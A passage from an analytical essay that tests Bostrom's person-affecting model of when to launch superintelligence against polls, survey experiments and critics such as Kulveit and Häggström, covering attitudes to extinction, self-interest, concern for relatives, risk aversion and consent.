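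Parfit was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger one. Schubert and colleagues gave other participants one of four other versions of the task. One version was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that made people infertile but killed nobody. The other two included either a reminder to consider the long-term consequences or a description of a long and wonderful future for humanity if it survived. A second study repeated all five versions in the United States. The table gives the share who thought the final step was the bigger one.

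| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version is close to the question that the LessWrong commenter imagined asking politicians. Without any deaths to think about, more people focused on the loss of the future, but they were still a minority in both countries. (In the United States the rise from 19% to 29% could also have been chance.)

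Barnett quoted the study's conclusion that people asked in the simplest way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Schubert and colleagues warn that these answers may not be people's considered views, because many participants had apparently not thought about the long term. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to think the final step, to extinction, was the bigger one.

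Even the 23% figure isn't evidence of selfishness, because participants who thought the first 80% of deaths mattered most were thinking about billions of strangers. Their judgment roughly matches a person-affecting view of catastrophe, but the study didn't offer anyone a longer life in return for the risk, so it can't show whether they would accept Bostrom's trade.

The last row of the table suggests that the promise of a very good future can make people more cautious. In Bostrom's model, a better life after a successful launch usually gives people a reason to hurry, but in the experiment, a better future made extinction seem worse. Someone who hears that AI could end war and disease might therefore want humanity to take its time so that it doesn't waste the opportunity. Few people may reason this way at present, since the Americans in Schubert and colleagues' first study expected the future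 to be only about as good as the present.

Later work found a similar mixture of concern and low priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed small samples in the United States and China. In each sample, 66–70% said extinction within the next century would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die, none of which concerns the respondent's own lifespan.

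When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another sample, participants ranked extinction risk sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

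The researchers then tried to change people's priorities by first asking some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold they set for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet they were no more willing than others to put extinction ahead of issues such as health care. Unlike a timing model, people apparently don't rank these issues by multiplying a probability by a loss.

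The low priority people give to preventing extinction is only weak evidence against the idea that concern for humanity affects the polls on AI. Someone who ranks health care above preventing extinction can still tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, unless they believe that slower AI means worse health care.

People also differ in how much they care about distant generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, to measure this. People with higher scores were more worried about extinction and more supportive of policies to protect future generations. If such values shape opinion on AI, high scorers should favor slowing it down more strongly than others who see the same risks and benefits.

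Questionnaires about the future can exaggerate concern, however. In a discussion of *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, one reader warned that people will often agree with both a statement and its opposite. One question in the survey avoided this problem by making people choose between two equally happy civilisations that each last a million years, one with a billion people per generation and one with ten billion. On average, respondents slightly preferred the smaller one. Many people thus seem to want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible, a less demanding view than the one Barnett attacks.

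### Self-interest in political opinion

In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed research on whether people favour policies that would benefit them, and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect. In the 1970s, for example, white parents whose children might have to take a bus to a racially mixed school were not much more opposed to such schemes than other white people. General political outlook and attitudes to race predicted white people's answers much better.

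The exceptions mostly occur when the stakes are large, clear and certain. Californian homeowners, who could work out how much they would save, were especially keen on the 1978 property tax cut. Donald Green and Ann Gerken (1989) found that smokers opposed smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes much more than non-smokers did.

A longer life through AI would be a large benefit, but it is neither clear nor certain. Based on this research, we would expect the prospect to have little influence on opinion, even among people who badly want to live longer. Older people's lack of impatience is therefore weaker evidence about their values than it first seems. An 80-year-old would have a stake more like the smoker's if a company announced an AI-designed drug that reversed ageing in monkeys and regulators proposed to delay it by five years.

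In *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014), Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that the older research underestimated the influence of self-interest. They say researchers defined it too narrowly, as immediate material gain, when people's interests also include those of their families and social allies. They also object to holding party and ideology constant, because people may choose a party partly out of self-interest, in which case controlling for party removes some of the effect of self-interest.

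The raw percentages by age don't have this second problem because they aren't adjusted for party, and they still show no sign of impatience among older people. The argument about families is more relevant. A grandfather who wants slower AI for his grandchildren's sake is following his interests by Weeden and Kurzban's definition, but departing from them by Bostrom's narrower one, which counts only the grandfather's own years.

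Studies of automation give some idea of whether people answer survey questions with themselves or society in mind. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues surveyed Spanish workers, most of whom thought new technology had been good for their workplace. Those who feared it would replace them tended to support policies to slow technological change, but were hardly more likely than others to want compensation. Fear for one's own job can therefore increase support for a slower pace, at least among the minority who feel it.

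*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang 2019) reports three experiments in the United States in which Baobao Zhang gave workers information about jobs lost to automation. The information convinced them that American jobs were in danger but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Perhaps, like many Americans, they thought the danger was to other people's jobs. However, Zhang did not ask whether they wanted slower automation, the policy that the worried Spanish workers preferred.

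American polls suggest that many people who want slower AI don't expect it to harm them personally. YouGov's figures from around the start of June 2026 imply that at least three in ten people thought AI was advancing too quickly but didn't expect to be worse off. Fewer than half expected it to harm the economy, so worry about the wider economy can't explain the views of everyone who thought AI was advancing too quickly either.

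### Children, grandchildren and parents

Care for relatives is the most obvious reason for an older person to want a later launch than the model recommends. Bostrom acknowledges this, but points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. He thinks the two effects might be "roughly a wash". The same goes for friends, since very old people may have few left to worry about them and very young people haven't had time to make many.

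Even if he is right about the population as a whole, caring about relatives can greatly change an individual's answer. Suppose a woman with ten years left values a grandchild's expected years of life as much as her own, and the grandchild has 60 years left. With constant hazards, the average of their two hazards replaces *m*₀ in the condition for an immediate launch. The highest risk at which she should want to launch at once then falls from 48% to 35%, or to 24% with four such grandchildren. The table shows how long she should wait, again assuming safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

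| Grandchildren who count as much as she does | Constant hazard, risk today 50% | Rising hazard, risk today 20% | Rising hazard, risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 4 months | No wait | About 2½ years |
| One | About 4 years | No wait | About 7 years |
| Four | About 9 years | About 6 years | About 20 years |

A grandmother should want an immediate launch in all three cases if the hazard is constant and the risk today is 20%. Otherwise, if she is devoted and has four grandchildren, she should want a long delay, even if she will probably not live to see the launch. She could then answer "too fast" to a question about pace without misunderstanding the model or doubting the technology.

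This explanation is incomplete, because the same calculation applies to young people. A grandchild who values one grandmother's life as much as their own adds up the same two lives as she does, and should want the same launch date. Equal care in both directions can therefore explain why old and young people agreed in Pew's February survey, but not why old people were more cautious than young ones in the Axios Harris poll and YouGov's early May poll.

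That would require older people's care for the young to be stronger, or to involve more people, than young people's care for the old. Both are plausible. An 80-year-old may have three children and seven grandchildren, while a 22-year-old has at most four grandparents. People also tend to put the young first. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Sparing the young over the old was among the strongest preferences, though it was weaker in some countries, particularly in East Asia.

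Caring about a relative doesn't always lead people to favour caution. The parent of a child with an incurable disease has a strong reason to want faster medical research, even if the parent is young and healthy. A grandparent who worries about a grandchild's job, rather than their survival, is considering something the timing model doesn't include.

Comparing older people who have children or grandchildren with people of the same age who have none would directly test whether care for younger relatives explains older people's caution about AI. If it does, those without children or grandchildren should be more impatient. Published polls on the pace of AI rarely, if ever, make this comparison, and an ordinary survey would be too small for it. Perhaps one in seven Americans over 65 has no children, so a poll of 2,000 adults would include only about 60 of them. A pollster could combine several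 surveys or ask respondents whom they were thinking of when they answered.

### Objections to the new world itself

Some people may not want the world that a successful launch would bring, even if it were safe and everyone shared in it. In the hobby pollster's surveys, only 51% of Americans thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well while robots did the rest. A quarter opposed the idea. The pollster had expected at least 80% support. He suspected that the robots had put people off, but support fell to 38% when he tried a version in which goods appeared by magic and nobody lost anything.

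One explanation is that people find meaning in necessary work. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, roughly seven in ten workers have usually said they would keep working even if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. Someone who feels useful because others depend on their work might see little value in a job that robots could do just as well.

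But love of work can't be the whole explanation. Only 39% favoured a third version, in which everybody earned ten times as much as now, after inflation, even though it didn't rule out working. Respondents may have suspected a catch, such as higher prices or a few people ending up with most of the money. Some people also answer "no" to hypothetical questions about situations they think are impossible. The 51% is therefore an uncertain measure of how many people would welcome a world where work is optional.

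People also seem to judge such changes differently for themselves and for society. Most of the hobby pollster's respondents wanted eternal youth for themselves, but only 35% thought developing the technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity. Another 35% thought it should not, and the rest were unsure. Some people may support the technology without considering it a top priority, but the difference is also consistent with people wanting a long life while worrying about a world in which everyone had one.

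Kulveit's point about living in a world one understands is harder to test with a poll. Bostrom replied that AI might help, because it could explain things better than people can, and that most people already use devices and depend on institutions they don't understand. But somebody does understand phones and central banks, and voters can at least hope to hold that person responsible. An explanation from a machine might not reassure people who want humans to stay in charge.

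Religious and conservative objections are much older than AI. The stories of Icarus, the Tower of Babel and Frankenstein are warnings against reaching too far, and in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* the hero seeks immortality but fails to keep it. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that many people might find biological immortality and superintelligence almost as repellent as the end of humanity. In Pew's 2013 survey on living to 120, 58% of Americans agreed that treatments to extend life that far would be fundamentally unnatural. In later Pew research on gene editing and brain implants, people who were more religious were more likely to think such enhancements cross a line.

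Older Americans are more religious on average, so objections of this kind could contribute to their caution. But these objections are also more common among conservatives, and in September Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say that AI was developing too fast. If the wish to leave human life as it is were the main reason for wanting slower AI, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps many conservatives don't connect the pace of AI with changes to human nature, or perhaps party loyalty matters more.

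People who object to the world superintelligence would create would presumably still object if researchers proved it safe. The 30% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI probably include most of these people, along with others who think such a proof is impossible. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking whether they would still object if the proof existed, though some respondents would no doubt refuse to accept the premise.

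## What the disagreement turns on

People who doubt AI's benefits, or doubt that they will get a share of them, dispute the timing models' factual assumptions. People who dislike risking their lives, or who care what happens after they die, have different values from those the models assume. Evidence can settle the factual dispute, so if doubt explains most of the caution, an affordable drug that visibly reversed ageing should make the public much more impatient for AI. The drug might change little if the caution comes mostly from values.

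### Several mild reasons at once

On their own, most of the explanations have to be fairly strong to justify refusing a launch. Take a person with 40 years left who discounts the future at 3% and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. If they have no doubt about the benefit, they need a γ of about 0.62 to refuse, well above Bostrom's highest value of 0.35. But a real person probably has some doubt and some dislike of risk. With both, launching now is better than never launching only if

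*b* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*u*(*V*₀)/(*u*(*V*₁) − *u*(*V*₀))].

*b* is again the chance that a success would greatly lengthen the person's life, *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the discounted values of an ordinary life and a 1,400-year one, and *u* is the risk-aversion formula. With Bostrom's medium γ of 0.26, a person with 40 years left values an ordinary life 65% as much as the very long one, so the second bracket is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.85. At a 20% risk the first bracket is a quarter, so the person should refuse if *b* is below about 46%. A person with ten years left values the ordinary life only 34% as much, and should refuse at the same risk if *b* is below about 13%.

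A middle-aged person can fall below 46% without being unusually sceptical or timid. An old person has to be much more doubtful, unless they have other reasons. The table adds two such reasons from earlier sections: a ten-year wait before the treatment reaches ordinary people, and the view that humanity's end would be a further loss as bad as one's own death. It gives the lowest *b* that justifies a launch at a 20% risk, with 3% discounting throughout.

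| Assumptions | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | 7.7% | 32% | 48% |
| γ of 0.26 | 13% | 46% | 69% |
| γ of 0.26 and concern for humanity | 26% | 93% | Launch never worth it |
| γ of 0.26 and a ten-year wait for treatment | 42% | 78% | Launch never worth it |
| All of these | 84% | Launch never worth it | Launch never worth it |

Whether people's values alone justify refusing, or they also need to doubt the benefit, depends on their age. The person with 60 years left and some concern for humanity should refuse even if they are certain of the benefit. The person with 40 years left and the same values should launch if they are certain, but refuse if they have some doubt. The person with ten years left needs more reasons to refuse. Suppose they are 80% sure that a treatment will exist, see an even chance that people like them will be offered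 it, and expect it ten years late. Their *b* is then 40%, just under the limit of 42%, so they should refuse.

All of this depends on the risk of extinction from AI. The average British estimate of that risk is 9%. At that level, the limits would be about 60% lower, and the person with 40 years left should refuse only if *b* is below 18%.

Age makes an even bigger difference to how long a self-interested person should want to wait. Suppose two people give the benefit an even chance, have a γ of 0.26, and expect the risk to fall from 20% by a tenth every year. The one with 40 years left should want to wait about nine years, and the one with ten years left about three months. If they give the benefit only a one-in-four chance, the first should want to wait 13 or 14 years and the second about two. Self-interest may therefore explain why a middle-aged person wants to wait a decade, but it is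 a less plausible explanation for an 80-year-old who wants the same.

Few respondents do anything like this arithmetic. It shows which combinations of reasons would justify caution, but people may be cautious for reasons that would not justify it.

### What each explanation predicts

Results from a Future of Life Institute survey mostly count against the idea that people are cautious about AI because they doubt it will become powerful. If that were the reason, people who expect powerful AI should want it sooner. The survey gave respondents a short test of what current AI can do. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to expect somebody to develop superhuman AI (77% vs. 54%), and they were more enthusiastic about some benefits, such as curing diseases, which more of them called a good reason to build expert-level AI (91% vs. 68%). But they were also more likely to call possible extinction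 a good reason not to build superhuman AI (79% vs. 48%) and to support strong regulation. Knowing more about AI seems to make both its benefits and its dangers more believable.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable gave different answers. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI, many of whom have a financial reason to support it. But 39% of low scorers also supported it, even though an immediate pause was the second most popular approach in that group. Some low scorers probably agreed with whatever the interviewer proposed, which makes comparisons between the groups less reliable. These answers don't measure *b* either, since a person can be sure that superhuman AI is coming and doubt that it will benefit them.

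If distrust explains the caution, people who trust the companies should want AI to move faster, and they do, though the link is weak. A guarantee that everyone would share in the benefits should also reduce the caution. The hobby pollster nablatheta tried something similar with the question about living forever in perfect health. Some respondents had written that only the very rich would get longer lives, or that the planet would be overcrowded, so he ran a version in which both problems were already solved. The answers hardly changed. He guesses that people object more from a general feeling than from any specific worry. However, 66% had said yes to the original question, so there were not many people left to persuade.

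People who dislike risk and people who worry about others should both stay cautious about AI even when promised benefits. There is some evidence of this in the institute's survey, where 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI and 64% were "not bought in" to developing it under current conditions, so at least 22% gave both answers. Changing who bears the risk would separate the two explanations. Someone who only dislikes risk should be as wary of a dangerous operation on themselves as of a dangerous AI launch, while someone who worries about everyone else should mind the operation much less. Of the explanations considered, only concern for younger relatives predicts a difference between parents and childless people of the same age.

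Cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, is a rough comparison because it offers a chance of a very long life and endangers nobody. One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that the argument for accepting a high risk from AI is an even better argument for cryonics. Yet only 27% of nablatheta's respondents wanted to be preserved, and 46% did not, even when promised that they could be revived a few decades later and live forever. Fear for humanity can't explain their reluctance. Bostrom suggested in reply that people reject cryonics partly because it would mean a long break from their social lives. Whatever the reason, people can want to live forever and still turn down a particular way of doing it.

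### Experiments so far

No published experiment seems to have varied AI's benefits, risks and speed together. The closest is by Lundgren and Tallberg, whose respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave control to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks before each topic. They chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, a gap roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features.

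Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, the experiment shows that a stated priority for safety increases support. But "innovation" is a vague benefit, and none of the proposals offered anyone a longer life or gave a probability of disaster. People who expected AI to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly than others did. That fits self-interest if they expected the effects to be bad, and it suggests that a bigger personal stake does not necessarily make people more eager for AI. Respondents with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, whereas Bostrom's model predicts that people with comfortable lives will be more willing to wait.

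Other experiments have varied how AI is described to people. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, while pictures, including menacing film robots, made no difference by themselves. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. Information about benefits can therefore reduce caution, at least for a while, but these studies can't show whether it does so by changing people's beliefs or by improving their mood.

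The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers the June poll in which voters chose between a ban, guardrails and no regulation. That poll varied the policies but not the benefits of AI.

The website *Should we build ASI* (artificial superintelligence) asks visitors to vote on something much closer to Bostrom's gamble: whether to build an AI that has a 90% chance of producing a utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, medicine can cure every disease, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. A visitor who takes these terms as given can't object that the benefit is unlikely or that only the rich would get it. With 3% discounting and a γ of 0.26, a person with 40 years left to live should vote yes on longevity alone, unless they regard the end of humanity as about four times as bad as their own death.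 For a person with ten years left, the threshold is about 16 times.

Most people who vote on such a website already find the question interesting, so the result can't represent public opinion. The vote also lacks an option to wait, which most cautious respondents seem to want.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would put the same kind of gamble to a representative sample and change one part of it at a time. Before reading anything, respondents would give their age, health, number of children, and their own estimates of *b* and the catastrophe probability. They would then choose between pairs of plans for launching superintelligence, with the date, risk and benefits set at random, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of choices.

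| Change to the plan | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Success is certain to end ageing | Low belief | Caution falls, most of all among people who began with a low *b* |
| The law also guarantees everyone the treatment | Distrust | Caution falls further, most of all among people who distrust companies and government |
| The same risk and benefit, in a treatment for the respondent alone | Aversion to risk | People are about as cautious as before |
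| The same private treatment | Values beyond one's own survival | People accept much more risk than in the launch |

The last two rows compare the same pair of questions, so the difference would show how much of the caution is personal. Some of that difference could come from a dislike of imposing risks on strangers rather than concern for humanity's future. Comparing parents with childless people would help separate these motives, as would asking about a launch that endangers one city instead of the whole world.

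Such choices would also show how much extra risk people accept to have the launch a year sooner, which can be compared directly with the model's predictions. In the constant-hazard version without discounting, if launching next year carries a 10% risk, a person with ten years left should accept a risk of about 18.5% to launch now, a person with 40 years left about 12%, and a person with 60 years left 11.4%. If old and young respondents all refused to accept more than a fraction of a percentage point of extra risk, the hope of a longer life would have little influence on their choices, even when a pollster had just described it.

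The experiment would have to be large. A sample of 6,000 American adults would include about 1,300 people over 65. If half of them read about guaranteed access, the pollster could reliably detect a difference of around eight points between the two halves.

A harder problem is that people may not believe what a pollster tells them to assume. One reader of nablatheta's results compared such questions to an offer from a genie who grants wishes in ways that ruin them. A respondent told that AI will certainly end ageing may put the chance at 20% and answer accordingly. Their disbelief would then look like risk aversion. The pollster could ask afterwards how likely respondents had thought the promised benefit was, and check whether those who believed in it were less cautious.

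### Interests and stated preferences

Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether public caution counts against the timing model. Bostrom says it need not, because what people say they want can differ from what is good for them. His footnote lists possible reasons for the difference, including different beliefs about risk and benefit, concern for others, error, and beliefs about matters the model sets aside, such as theology. A person who expects an afterlife may see less to gain from a thousand more years on Earth. Some people may also want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence, which would make the public look more impatient than its interest in survival warrants.

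If people's beliefs differ from the model's assumptions, the model may still describe their interests when it is run with their estimates. If they care about their grandchildren, the model leaves out part of what they were considering. The model would give people a reason to change their answer only if they have misunderstood their own interests. Showing that they have requires separate evidence, such as people becoming less cautious once they understand the trade-off, because without it one could dismiss any unwelcome poll as a mistake.

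Social desirability, the desire to give a respectable answer, probably explains only a small part of the gap between the polls and the models' predictions. Very few people say that AI is developing too slowly, so a great many would have to be hiding their impatience for this to explain most of the gap. Most of nablatheta's respondents said that they would like to live forever, so wanting that can't be very embarrassing to admit.

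Poll results could differ from the model for so many reasons that hardly any result could refute it. That is reasonable for a calculation of people's interests, just as a surgeon's survival statistics can be correct even if a patient declines the operation. For the same reason, the model can't show that people secretly want a faster launch.

### The patient's wishes

Jan Kulveit's objection starts from the surgery comparison. He reads it as ignoring the patient's preferences and letting a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and may want an analysis of the trade-offs to help. He added that the process that decides AI's future will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know how different choices would affect different people.

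Bostrom is right that estimating an operation's effects is separate from deciding who may consent to it. His model also includes some of the patient's preferences, through the discount rate and γ. But he takes γ from averages in health economics, and a real patient can refuse for reasons that no such average includes. A surgeon has to accept that refusal. Launching AI would be like performing one operation on eight billion people, and nobody has asked for their consent. Polls are the closest substitute, so Kulveit's point has more force in deciding whether to launch than in estimating what a launch would do.

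Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He imagines asking an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that person to rudely dismiss the question rather than accept a risk of 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about their true preferences. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% chance of death on everyone for the sake of longer lives.

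The 95% figure is an extreme case that requires little or no discounting and no real prospect of making AI safer. The general objection also applies at lower risks, since a launch at a 20% risk can be optimal under the model for people who would be appalled by the idea. His imagined respondent's answer is harder to interpret, because someone who thinks the question is absurd has not yet formed a preference about it and might accept some risk, or none, after a week's thought.

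The two men also disagree about what makes a life go well. If well-being consists of healthy, enjoyable years, a person's wish that humanity outlive her affects her interests only through her peace of mind, if at all. If it consists at least partly of getting what one wants, extinction harms her by defeating that wish. One reader of Bostrom's paper noted that a person-affecting view can account for this by counting humanity's survival as a benefit to each living person who wants it. On that view, polls of well-informed people would be evidence about their interests, and strong enough evidence that they favor caution would count against the model's results.

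Häggström would also require consent. He concedes that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He calls Bostrom's silence on the subject "shockingly elitist". A vote on building superintelligence would probably fail in the United States today, since three-quarters of nablatheta's respondents thought it was a bad idea.

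People with the least time left are always a minority, which is a problem for majority voting. Bostrom worries that if the decision always lies with people who are neither very old nor very sick, each new cohort may find its own reasons for delay. Healthy 25-year-olds already have about as low a yearly risk of death as he expects after a successful launch, so they could gain from waiting a little longer for as long as safety kept improving. A whole electorate would be less patient, and in the constant-hazard model, voters with 40 years left on average should agree to a launch once its risk has fallen to 19%. Requiring consent would therefore delay a launch without necessarily preventing it if voters follow their own interests, but the polls give little sign that they do.

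### One part of ethics at a time

Bostrom's main defence is that he was not trying to give a complete answer. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to work out what each part implies separately. Some of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions, and he asked whether critics would condemn those papers too. Philosophers routinely do this kind of work, and without it nobody would know how strongly concern only for people now alive supports an early launch.

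How much Bostrom's results under the person-affecting view matter depends on how one combines competing moral views. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the person-affecting view and 1% confident in the impersonal one. If they multiply each view's stakes by their confidence in it, the impersonal view easily outweighs the person-affecting one, because 1% of a hundred quadrillion future lives is still vastly more than eight billion. In Bostrom's moral parliament, each view instead gets influence in proportion to its seats, so the interests of living people would still count for a lot and his results would matter much more.

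Another risk is that people will quote the results without the assumptions. Kulveit expected this, and Bostrom agreed it was plausible. Häggström goes further and calls Bostrom's passage limiting the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause". That is harsh, since the paper's subtitle mentions "existing people", but the complaint has some basis. Bostrom states without qualification that developing superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, and someone who gives weight to future generations could reasonably disagree.

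Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality. The model does not imply that, because *b* was close to zero for most of history. With a 1% risk of catastrophe and 3% discounting, a person with 40 years left should refuse if *b* is below 1.3%, and *b* was far lower for any alchemist's elixir. Overestimating *b* is dangerous, however. If ten generations in a row had each taken a 10% risk of extinction for a cure that didn't work, humanity would have had only about a one-in-three chance of surviving.

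Bostrom also cited spending to support his view that governments mostly serve the living. They spend far more on services for present citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and by borrowing they may even take more from future generations than they give. The point about borrowing is weaker, because future generations also inherit the roads, schools and knowledge that some of the money paid for.

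The reader who had raised climate and nuclear policy accepted that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity dies out as long as everyone now alive is happy. Even a tiny concern for future people can matter when there could be so many of them. If a government gave each of a hundred quadrillion possible future people a millionth of the weight of a living person, extinction would involve a further loss about 12 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. The highest risk worth taking, with 3% discounting and no risk aversion, would then fall from 44% to between 5% and 6%. But such a government would also value cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point as highly as saving about a billion living people, and no government spends money as if it did.
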